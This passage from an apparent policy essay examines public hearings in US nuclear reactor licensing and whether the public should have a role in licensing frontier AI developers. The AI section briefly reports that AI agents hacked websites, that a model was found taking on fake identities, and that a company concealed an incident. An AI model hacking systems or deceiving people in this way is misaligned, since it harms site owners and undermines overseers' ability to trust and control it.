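The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that a plan like this amounted to changing the license, which would give the public a right to a hearing. A licensing board agreed in May 2013, partly because it concluded that the restart would let Edison run the reactor outside the limits of its existing license. On June 7 Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. It blamed the uncertainty over when it could restart the reactor, which the ruling had made worse. In December the Commission set the board's ruling aside because the closure had left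 nothing to decide.

Friends of the Earth hired engineers who criticized the new design and the restart plan. But the leak had already exposed the problem, and by the time the group got its ruling, the reactors had been shut for more than 15 months and Edison and the NRC's inspectors had worked out most of the cause. The group's contribution was to win the right to test the restart plan in public, but Edison abandoned the plan before anyone used that right.

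Whether the closure made people safer depends on whether the restart plan was sound, and no board ever heard the evidence. A reactor that never restarts can't burst a steam generator tube, but by that standard closing any reactor for any reason improves safety. The case is better evidence that intervenors can affect a company's decisions than that hearings find defects.

### What the hearings missed

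Critics can point to several serious problems that intervenors overlooked, even at plants where they fought hard. At Three Mile Island, one of the main disputes over the license for Unit 2 was whether a large airliner might crash into it. The 1979 accident began with a pump failure, after which a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues about it in writing, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

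Intervenors at the Diablo Canyon plant in California spent years arguing about earthquakes in litigation that did not catch a basic mistake in the earthquake calculations. In September 1981, days after the NRC had licensed the plant for low-power tests, an engineer at the company that owned it found that colleagues had used the wrong reactor's diagrams to calculate how strong some pipe supports had to be. The NRC suspended the license in November.

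Hearings can't be expected to catch everything. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. No license decision was pending, so there was no hearing in which anyone could have raised the problem. Boards are also not investigators, and the NRC's digest cites a 1995 Commission decision that they have no training or experience in judging whether raw evidence deserves an investigation. Inspectors and plant workers therefore have to do most of the work of finding defects.

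The NRC staff may also already be working on the issues a petitioner raises. In 1992 a licensing board considered a petition about a waste site in Utah from someone who lacked standing. According to the NRC, the board saw no public interest in a hearing because the staff and the applicant were already working on the same issues.

When intervenors do win, the issue may have little to do with the reactor's equipment or how it would behave in an accident. In 2012, opponents of a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs won outright by persuading a licensing board that the applicant was ineligible for a license because a French company owned it. Environmental contentions are common, but the law behind them requires the NRC to study and disclose a project's effects, not to choose the safest option, so winning one may only get the agency to publish a better document.

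*Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan 2025) recommends that the NRC apply its admission standards more strictly and reserve hearings for matters that "genuinely and significantly affect licensing outcomes." This is sensible, but it's hard to tell at the start of a case which matters will do so. In early 2006 nobody could have known whether the Oyster Creek contention would lead to measurements of the steel or only to another round of filings.

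Some environmental disputes do bear on safety. At Indian Point, New York State argued that Entergy had underestimated the time and cost of cleaning up the area after a severe accident. Companies compare the cost of a safety improvement with the damage it might prevent, so underestimating cleanup costs makes improvements look less worthwhile. The licensing board ruled for Entergy, but the commissioners overruled the board in May 2016. Lyman (2016), in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*, thought the decision might well improve the way the NRC estimates the effects of accidents. The decision came too late to do much for Indian Point itself, which closed by 2021.

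Critics often cite whistleblowers as people who find defects without hearings. George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained in the 1990s about how the plant handled used fuel. When neither the company nor the NRC acted, Galatis petitioned the agency to shut the plant for 60 days. All three reactors were off line by the end of March 1996, soon after *Time* put Galatis on its cover. One never restarted, and the other two were down for more than two years.

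But whistleblowers and intervenors often need each other, because intervenors usually lack inside knowledge and employees whose managers won't listen need someone else to tell. The Byron and Comanche Peak intervenors relied on people who had worked at those plants, and the hearings gave those people a place to testify where the company had to answer.

### Reading the win rate

The fullest list of successes comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which credited the public with 26 safety improvements between 1975 and 1984. Intervenors in license cases obtained 13 of these at individual plants, and the other 13 applied to reactors generally (Lochbaum 2016, *Public Safety Improvements*). In several of the plant cases, the intervenors took up warnings from whistleblowers whom the company or the NRC had ignored.

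The list shows that intervenors have done some good, but not how often, because an advocacy group compiled it and left out the cases in which intervenors achieved nothing. Some of the later improvements Lochbaum describes did not come from hearings. In 2003, for example, the antinuclear campaigner Paul Gunter objected at a public meeting to a draft rule that would have let plants rely on workers to operate fire-damaged equipment by hand whenever this was "feasible." Gunter said it was also feasible, though not likely, that he would become a nuclear engineer. The NRC soon dropped the word and wrote more definite criteria.

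Nobody appears to have published a complete count of how contested reactor cases ended. Of 17 Commission decisions covered by the NRC (1996), only one reviewed the final outcome of a case. It concerned experiments at the University of Missouri, and the Commission essentially upheld the license. The rest rejected appeals or dealt with procedural questions while cases were still under way. The NRC (1997) counted 44 new cases over four years, of which about eight (18 percent) involved reactor licensing. With so few cases, one unusual plant could change the win rate considerably.

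Intervenors seldom win outright. The NRC eventually issued all four of the combined licenses that went through an evidentiary hearing after 2008, including the one for Levy County. But one would expect a low win rate whether intervenors were useless or very useful, so the rate is little evidence either way.

Suppose intervenors file 100 contentions, of which 20 identify real flaws and 80 are mistaken. The applicants fix 15 of the real flaws before a ruling, and the board dismisses those contentions as moot. It then rules for the intervenors on the remaining five and against them on the 80 mistaken ones. The intervenors win 5 of 85 rulings, or about 6 percent, although all 20 flaws have been or will be fixed. But if the NRC staff had already asked for those 15 corrections, the intervenors would have the same win rate and would have contributed only five of the fixes.

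Lawyers and economists call this a selection problem. George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed in 1984 that disputes that reach a judgment are not typical of all disputes, because parties tend to settle those with a predictable result. A reactor applicant can also remove a dispute altogether by changing its application. Applicants are most likely to do this when they expect to lose, so the contentions left for the board are mostly the weaker ones.

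The NRC made a similar inference from outcomes in its March proposal. Orrick reports that one reason it gave for abolishing discretionary intervention was that boards had rarely granted it and that considering the requests took effort without materially affecting the results. That is a good argument that the effort was wasted, but it is little evidence of what the excluded experts would have contributed, since boards hardly ever let them in.

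A better study would follow each contention from the day someone filed it. Researchers could compare the application before and after, and check whether the staff had already questioned the applicant on the same point and whether any change affected the plant itself. The NRC publishes most of the documents they would need, with dates. The study would still miss mistakes that people avoided because they expected a challenge. But it could separate cases like Oyster Creek, where the company changed its plans soon after the board admitted a contention, from cases where the staff would have obtained the same change without a hearing.

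## Do hearings make a license legitimate?

A hearing might be worth holding even if it changes nothing about the reactor. A farmer downstream has to live with the risk whether or not the reactor's flood estimate was wrong, and many people feel that the government owes the farmer more than a notice that it has granted the license. They think a hearing adds legitimacy, which gives people, including those who lose, good reason to accept a decision.

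### A moral claim and a measurement

The argument that hearings make a license legitimate is partly moral. The reactor's neighbors did not choose the risk, and most of the benefit goes to the owners and to electricity customers elsewhere. The government lets a company impose that risk when it issues a license, so on this view it owes the neighbors reasons they can examine and a chance to answer them before the decision is final, even if the hearing makes nobody happier about the reactor.

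Whether the neighbors see the license as legitimate after a hearing is a separate question, which a survey can measure. Legal scholars call this sociological legitimacy. *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, a draft law article by Feinstein and Walters, describes it as a belief that officials are using power in a justified way, which leads people to accept even outcomes they disagree with.

A town that loses can be furious even when the licensing board gives careful reasons, and people can leave a friendly evening meeting feeling heard even though no official has to act on what they said. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that people like fair procedures so much that officials could use them to manipulate the public. The mandatory hearings that the NRC designed in 2026 have up to three hours of public comment and no rulings. People might rate them well in a survey even if they do little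 to make a license morally legitimate.

### Do people accept bad news from a fair process?

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied how people react to different ways of settling legal disputes. They found that people were willing to let somebody else decide as long as they could present their own side. People accept an unfavorable decision more readily if they think the process was fair, a broader pattern that later researchers called the fair process effect.

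Feinstein and Walters tested whether Americans value this kind of participation in federal agencies. They asked 4,050 people, half Trump voters and half Harris voters, to read about a proposal to raise the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Each person read one of nine accounts, chosen at random, of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would decide, then rated the agency on eight qualities, such as fairness and trustworthiness. The table gives the average ratings for six of the accounts.

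| How the FAA would decide | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| On its own | 4.42 |
| After inviting written comments | 4.57 |
| With a comment from an official "public advocate" | 4.75 |
| After a panel of ordinary people votes on options | 4.76 |
| After seeking out comments from a balanced range of groups | 4.88 |
| After airlines, unions, safety advocates and passengers try to agree on a proposal, followed by written comments | 5.05 |

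The best-rated process scored 0.63 points higher than no participation, or about half a standard deviation. Inviting comments, which is what agencies usually do, barely raised the score. Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers.

This is good evidence that people like agencies to consult widely, but weaker evidence for reactor hearings, because none of the versions had judges, opposing lawyers or a test for who could take part. The participants also never learned what the FAA decided, so none of them were judging the process after a decision they opposed.

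Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, studied people who didn't get the decision they wanted. In a typical experiment, people said whether they wanted their town to ban religious symbols in schools, then read who had made the decision and what it was. Across 27 experiments, getting the preferred outcome affected people's acceptance of the decision far more than the procedure did. The researchers don't deny that people care about fairness, but they argue that people who dislike an outcome also tend to judge the procedure more harshly.

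They also checked 500 earlier articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that changed the actual procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Much of the older evidence therefore shows only that people who call a process fair also accept its result, and they may call it fair because they like the result.

Studies of nuclear decisions disagree in much the same way. In *The Process Matters*, Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues (2012) asked three groups of 53, 56 and 83 people to rank scenarios for choosing a nuclear waste site in Switzerland. All three groups ranked the scenarios with a fair process highest, though ranking hypothetical scenarios is very different from accepting a real waste site nearby. In *Fair play in energy policy decisions*, Visschers and Siegrist (2012) used a large mail survey about replacing Switzerland's reactors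 and found that a fair procedure had only a small effect on whether people accepted the decision. A fair outcome and economic benefits mattered much more.

The most encouraging result for hearings comes from *Does Fairness Matter in the Context of Anger About Nuclear Energy* (Besley, 2012), a survey about expanding a nuclear plant in the southeastern United States. It found that procedural fairness mattered more to people who said they would be angry if the decision went against them. Those are presumably the people most likely to ask for a hearing. But the survey measured whether they would accept the decision process as satisfactory and legitimate, which they could do while still opposing the plant.

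These studies suggest that a fair hearing increases acceptance a little but won't reconcile committed opponents to a reactor. A legislator who wants hearings mainly to win people over will probably be disappointed. The moral case for hearings doesn't depend on winning people over, so these findings don't weaken it.

### What early observers saw

*Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, a 1974 book by the political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper, was one of the first close studies of reactor hearings. Ebbin and Kasper interviewed more than 100 people and spent 48 days at hearings, according to Duffey's review of the book. They examined the construction permit for the Midland plant in Michigan, the operating license for Vermont Yankee and the national hearing on emergency core cooling.

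Ebbin and Kasper judged the hearing process a failure. The hearings had become mostly a place to complain, and Friends of the Earth said the dialogue sometimes resembled "missing pages of Lewis Carroll." Ebbin and Kasper also thought the process heavily favored the applicant. Citizen groups had little money, while the utility could pass its costs on to customers. Neither the citizens nor the lawyers knew enough about the technology, and even the intervenors' scientists lacked data.

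Duffey, a professor of nuclear engineering who had worked for the AEC's reactor safety committee, was less sympathetic to the intervenors but had no higher opinion of the hearings. He thought they had produced some changes to the plants but had mainly lengthened the proceedings.

The procedure has changed a great deal since then, but some of the dissatisfaction has lasted. Hammond (2016), in *Public Participation in Risk Regulation*, looked at risks that people dread because they seem catastrophic, involuntary and beyond control. People who fear such risks often push for more formal procedures, which then leave them fewer ways to take part. The agency faces delay and higher costs, and the public may still be unhappy. NIRS, the antinuclear group that intervened at Levy County, has complained that the NRC did not act on the group's earlier calls to reform the participation rules.

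*Just Nuclear*, a 2026 law review article by Righetti, Lewis and colleagues, gives a more favorable account. It assesses the licensing of TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming for transparency, participation and accountability, and finds the procedures imperfect but substantial. The NRC usually puts documents online the day it releases them, although its inspector general found in 2015 that the online library broke several federal guidelines on public records. Anyone can ask to speak about a reactor's safety at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards without showing standing, but the committee doesn't have to reply. Parties to a case can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

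The article also defends the rule that only affected people can become parties, using the "all-affected interests principle" that people should have more say in a decision the more it affects them. This principle is a good reason to favor the farmer over a distant opponent of nuclear power. It supports the contention rule less well, because that rule can exclude the farmer for failing to find a hydrologist in time.

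### Whether to build at all

Many people come to a hearing because they don't want a reactor, but they can argue only about whether the proposed one meets the NRC's requirements. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that a contested hearing is not meant for a general discussion of a project's merits. An older review, *Evolution of the nuclear debate*, found that conflict over nuclear policy began with technical problems and shifted toward who had the authority to decide. A hearing about contentions is much better suited to the technical problems than to the question of authority.

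The limit is not absolute, because the environmental review of a new plant has traditionally covered the need for its electricity and the alternatives to building it. At Midland, intervenors argued that customers could save enough electricity to make the plant unnecessary. The Supreme Court decided the case together with one about Vermont Yankee, ruling in 1978 that the AEC could expect intervenors to do more than mention energy conservation and leave the agency to investigate it. Justice Rehnquist wrote that "time may prove wrong the decision to develop nuclear energy," but that Congress or the states had to make that judgment.

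This is a reasonable division of labor, since engineers and administrative judges have no special right to decide whether a country should use nuclear power. Righetti and colleagues point out that states can decide this, and that some have banned new reactors or require a vote first. In Wyoming, a state council also had to approve the Natrium project.

But suppose the farmer accepts every number in the application and still thinks the remaining risk is too high, which is a common objection. The licensing board can't hear a challenge to the NRC's regulations. The state can't act on the objection either, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that a state can refuse new reactors for economic reasons but can't regulate their radiation safety. The farmer therefore can't get an answer about this reactor from anyone with the power to stop it.

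### The staff's position

Intervenors also complain that the NRC staff are on the applicant's side by the time of a hearing. This was nearly always true under the old schedule, because the staff had usually finished their review and found the application acceptable.

The staff's support for an application at the hearing doesn't show that they are biased. They can spend months demanding corrections beforehand, so an application that gets through the review should be one they can defend. They also sometimes refuse applications. In January 2022 the NRC rejected one from Oklo, a reactor start-up, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. But an intervenor sees only the staff's final position, not the arguments that led to it, which makes the staff look more partisan than they may be.

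The earlier hearings under the 2026 rule may help. But the staff still answer petitions, so the first thing the farmer receives from the regulator may be a legal brief opposing a hearing.

### The ban on paying intervenors

The most practical complaint is about money. Contesting a license is expensive, and federal law stops the NRC from helping to pay for it.

In 1976 the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, advised that the NRC could pay intervenors if it needed their help to decide a case. The Commission declined, saying Congress should make that choice. Congress banned such payments in its annual spending laws from about 1980 and made the ban permanent in 1992. Money from the laws that fund the NRC may not be used to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate," parties who intervene in its proceedings.

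If the moral case for hearings is that people deserve a real opportunity to answer, the ban on funding intervenors weakens it more than any procedural rule does. Intervenors are expected to supply expert evidence at the very start, and an unpaid volunteer has less chance of doing that than a utility does. There are still decent arguments for the ban. Funding might encourage weak cases, taxpayers may object to paying for lawsuits against projects that Congress wants, and an agency that chose which of its critics to fund would gain power over them.

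The ban covers only this federal money, so a state or a charity can still pay for an expert. Applicants can too, as the company at Comanche Peak did when it settled. Ebbin and Kasper wanted to make applicants fund intervenors routinely. Duffey predicted that most applicants would deplore the idea.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, has run a participant funding program since 2011 and recovers the cost from the companies it regulates. Individuals, nonprofit groups and Indigenous nations can apply, and a committee independent of the regulator recommends who should get the money. Awards for a major hearing have generally totaled at most a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars, divided among several recipients. That could pay for a report by the farmer's hydrologist, but not for a full American-style case.

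Canadian intervenors also need less money because they have a smaller role in hearings. Anyone with an interest in the matter or useful expertise can ask to take part. They typically file a written submission and speak for about ten minutes, and the commissioners then ask questions, with no routine cross-examination. The hearing on a small reactor at Darlington, Ontario, took one day in October 2024 and about a week in January 2025, and the commission approved construction that April. Canada's regulator very rarely refuses a license, so it's hard to argue that funding has given opponents a veto. It's also hard to show that funding has changed many decisions.

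Ontario once tried funding intervenors on a much larger scale. A 1988 provincial law required applicants to pay for them in some large cases. When Ontario Hydro, the province's utility, proposed a 25-year plan that included new reactors, intervenors received more than C$20 million to challenge it. The hearing opened in 1991 and covered whether the province needed the power at all. The utility withdrew the plan in early 1993, before the hearing finished, as a recession reduced demand for electricity. Intervenors had correctly argued that the demand forecasts were too high, but the recession would probably have ended the plan without their challenge. Ontario let the funding law lapse in 1996.

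Britain's inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor was broader than American hearings are, but the government refused to fund objectors. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard evidence on safety, cost and whether the country needed the reactor, sitting for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. Objectors could cross-examine the state-owned generating board's witnesses, but most objectors relied on donations, while the board spent millions of pounds on its case. The inquiry partly made up for this imbalance by having its own lawyer and technical advisers test the evidence.

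Layfield recommended approval, the government gave its consent in March 1987, and the reactor started up in 1995. Objectors got a far more thorough answer than an American intervenor could expect. But ministers had announced in 1979 that they wanted a series of new reactors, and many objectors doubted that any evidence would have changed the result. An inquiry can't do much to make a decision legitimate if people think the government had already made it.

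Britain has since moved closer to the American approach. The Planning Act 2008 lets ministers settle the need for new reactors in a national policy statement put before Parliament, and the examination of each project must generally finish within six months.

### The reply from elections

Many people think a license gets its legitimacy from elections rather than hearings. Voters elect Congress, which decided to allow nuclear power and created the NRC, and the President, who appoints the commissioners. In their view, anyone who dislikes the result can vote for someone else, and a small group with a good lawyer shouldn't be able to override the majority. Feinstein and Walters note that most Supreme Court justices now treat presidential control as the main source of an agency's democratic accountability, or even the only one.

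The reply is strongest on whether to have reactors at all and much weaker on the flood estimate. American law has made a similar distinction for more than a century. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear property owners before charging them for paving their street, because the amount depended on the facts of each property. In 1915 it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all property in Denver without hearing every owner, because the owners could protect themselves through politics. A reactor license is closer to the paving case. It affects a limited group of people because of facts about one site, and they are too few to decide a national election.

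Righetti and colleagues combine the two sources of legitimacy. In their account, the NRC answers to the whole country for safety, while states and counties answer to local voters for everything else, and together the approvals should amount to a "robust social accord." That may be fair for Wyoming, but it depends on a state process as thorough as Wyoming's. They also argue that neither elections nor hearings make anyone consider whether a community already bears more than its share of industrial risk, because each approval covers only one project.

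Hearings can't supply everything that elections leave out. Jacobs (2024), in a law review article on energy regulation, argues that modest efforts to widen public participation can succeed, but that ambitious ones usually falter because they sacrifice expertise and effectiveness. By that standard, paying for an expert report would be a modest reform, while reopening national energy policy at every site would be an ambitious one.

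### Faster licensing and public trust

In 2025 and 2026, this question became part of an argument about the Trump administration's effort to speed up licensing. In *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation*, Hanson (2025) objected mainly to executive orders that told the Energy and Defense Departments to approve more reactors themselves. Both departments have long approved reactors for their own purposes, and a commercial reactor outside their sites still needs an NRC license. But the NRC publishes its technical reviews and gives people a formal way to challenge them, while the Energy Department has historically been far less open. Hanson warned that avoiding the NRC's process could make the industry lose the public confidence it needs. He was a Democratic NRC commissioner until President Trump fired him in June 2025, so he has a personal stake in the dispute.

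Righetti and colleagues were more worried about independence. They wrote that removing commissioners had undermined the NRC's ability to make its own decisions. A hearing before independent judges is worth less if the losing side's appeal goes to commissioners who fear being removed.

Public support for nuclear power is high, and supporters of faster licensing can cite it. Hanson agrees that support has never been higher, and Gallup found 61 percent of Americans in favor in 2025, about level with the 2010 peak. But people can favor nuclear power in general and still distrust the approval of a reactor near their home. The polls were also taken before the new procedures had produced many licenses, so they can't show how those procedures will affect trust.

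A second experiment by Feinstein and Walters gives some idea of how much delay people will accept. They showed 1,800 people pairs of FAA procedures that differed in how the public took part and how much time they added. People chose procedures that added four months 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for nine months, 49.6 percent for 25 months and 35.3 percent for eight and a half years. If people feel the same way about reactors, a nine-month hearing would lose an agency very little goodwill, while the longest past cases would have lost it a lot. However, none of the people in the experiment had money in a half-built plant or needed its electricity.

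Executive Order 14300 poses a more direct problem for the moral claim. It tells the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, and not to revisit risks that those departments have addressed. Hanson asked whether the public would be able to challenge the Energy Department's conclusions when such a design came to the NRC for a commercial license. If not, the farmer could have standing, a hydrologist and a place in the hearing, but still be unable to contest a safety finding that another agency had made without a hearing.

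## Should the public have a part in licensing AI developers?

Congress does not yet require a license for frontier AI models, but by early December 2026 its members had made three serious proposals for stopping the release of dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a license in the full sense, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

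| Bill | Does a model need approval? | Who tests it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Yes, before release | Independent verification organizations | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | It must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |
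| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | There are no binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organizations | Summary of a revised version out on November 19 |

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

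### What the bills offer the public

Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't mention public comment, hearings, petitions from outsiders, published reasons or court review for any of the three bills. The sponsors' announcements add little. Schiff's release, which Targeted News Service carried on December 3, promises oversight of the most dangerous AI development. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the SAFE AI Act will combine strong government oversight with "due process." That phrase usually refers to protections for the company whose model the government wants to block, and the release doesn't extend it to people the model might harm.

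Earlier versions of the FRONTIER Act would have made more information public. In June, the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explained that large developers would have to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, but would not need a license themselves. The version introduced in July included a public registry of developers and required the Government Accountability Office to check the auditors' independence every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A registry and published plans help people follow what a company is doing, but don't give them a say in whether it may release a model.

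So far the public has mostly been able to influence the bills themselves. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts and safety leaders for suggestions in November.

States could add their own public process, because none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a recent change. The June draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and in September Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

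### What a silent law would leave in place

If Congress passed a licensing law with no provisions for public participation, the Administrative Procedure Act would still give people some rights. When an agency writes general safety standards as regulations, it normally has to publish a draft, accept written comments from anyone and explain the final version. It can skip these steps for military and foreign affairs functions, or when it has good cause, such as an emergency. Anyone can also petition an agency to issue or change a regulation.

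The act gives outsiders a much smaller role when an agency decides on a single license, with no right to a hearing unless another law provides one. The NRC holds contested hearings because section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires them. An AI law without a similar section would probably let the regulator approve a model based on a file that only the regulator, the developer and the auditor had seen.

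If the law did not address the public's role in licensing AI developers, the Administrative Procedure Act would let anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a licensing decision sue, whether or not they took part in it. By contrast, only parties to an NRC case can challenge a reactor license. People challenging an AI license would also need standing in federal court, however. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a threatened injury generally has to be "certainly impending," which is hard to show for a model nobody has used yet. A developer whose model the government had blocked could easily show an injury, since it would be losing money every day. The regulator would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit when it refused a model than when it approved one.

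### Other plans

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures all rely on experts and officials, and none is a public proceeding.

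The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments. On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An outside auditor provides a useful second opinion, but each company chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. The accord doesn't require companies to get a license, so the public has no licensing decision to contest.

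In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to do it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly supported licensing at the time, and the political mood later turned against regulation. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal testing program. The bill's text on congress.wiki would have had that program draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization.

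### Risks people did not choose

The moral argument for a public role is much the same as for reactors: people should be able to question a decision that exposes them to a risk they didn't choose. Some industry leaders have accepted a version of this argument. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that they didn't know how to arrange this. Many Americans think AI exposes them to such a risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, cite a September poll in which 63 percent of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

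But the number of people at risk is also a reason to leave the matter to elections. The Supreme Court long ago required a hearing for owners charged for paving one Denver street, but not for a revaluation of the whole city, and AI seems closer to the second case. A reactor endangers an identifiable group around one site, but if a frontier model endangers everyone, the people at risk can act through their votes. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a permanent ban and a Cabinet-level AI department, and Congress is the right place to debate that kind of proposal.

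This reply works for some AI risks but not all. Some harms fall on particular people. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board. The site's owner had a complaint that most voters didn't share. An election held every two years also can't settle whether a particular model has passed a demanding enough safety test, which is a question of fact about one company's product.

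### Whose side the regulator is on

All three AI bills would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. That resembles the AEC's double role and is a reason to let outsiders see and question the regulator's decisions. The field is also very small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so many of the people qualified to judge their models have worked for one of them or might want to. The first director of CAISI's predecessor, for example, joined Anthropic in 2025. That move was not improper, but others like it will be hard to avoid.

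People on opposite sides of the debate worry about company influence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. On the other side, Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture."

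Broadcasting offers some evidence that outsiders can correct a regulator that is too comfortable with its licensees. In the 1960s the United Church of Christ and Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, opposed the license renewal of WLBT, a local TV station that favored segregation. Volunteers had watched and recorded a week of its programs. The Federal Communications Commission refused them a hearing, saying that listeners and viewers had no standing, and renewed the license for a year. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ordered a hearing, writing that the agency could not always be trusted to represent the audience by itself. The agency held the hearing but renewed the license again, and in 1969 the court threw out the renewal.

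WLBT also shows the weakness of the argument. A hearing run by the captured agency changed nothing, and the opponents needed a court to overrule the agency twice. If capture is the main worry, who the judges are and who can appeal matter more than how many people can speak. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff called a different remedy, truly independent monitors inside the companies, one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Monitors would see far more than a visitor to a hearing, but they could also grow sympathetic to the engineers they work beside. The NRC has long tried to limit this risk by moving its resident inspectors between plants.

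### What outsiders know

In the nuclear cases, intervenors often got their best evidence from whistleblowers or the applicant's documents. With AI, people outside a company sometimes find out directly what its systems can do. Irwin reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found an Anthropic model taking on several fake identities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that in September, security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. Anyone deciding whether to license OpenAI would want to hear from those researchers before accepting the company's account of its security.

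A developer might not tell an agency about such things. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German website for weeks and kept it quiet. The coalition complains in its letter that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. It asks for mandatory independent audits, binding standards and room for stronger state laws, but not for hearings or public comment, even though it has little trust in the companies.

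The June draft of the FRONTIER Act relied on mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. That may have been a sensible choice, since a regulator can learn about incidents without holding a hearing, and these measures would probably turn up more new facts than a public session. But a hearing requires the agency to respond. A licensing board has to rule on a contention it has admitted, whereas an official can file a researcher's warning and forget it.

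### Going to court instead

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

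The suit can support an argument for hearings, because people who cannot object before an agency will object somewhere else, possibly in a worse forum. California's unfair competition law is poorly suited to judging a frontier model. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, so the case could end without anyone examining how dangerous the models are. If the case does reach that question, a judge with no technical staff will have to decide what the world's leading AI companies may build. A specialist panel could at least follow the evidence, and it could attach a condition to a license instead of stopping all development.

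A right to a hearing probably wouldn't have prevented this suit, though. The nonprofits object to the whole enterprise, and a hearing on one model would probably exclude that objection, just as NRC hearings exclude the question of whether to have nuclear power. Reactor opponents also used hearings and lawsuits together. A hearing would be more likely to replace narrower suits, such as one over whether a developer had properly tested a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. To ensure that it did, Congress would have to bar people from suing unless they had been admitted to the hearing, as it did for reactors. Whoever controlled admission to the hearing would then also control who could sue.

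### Delay

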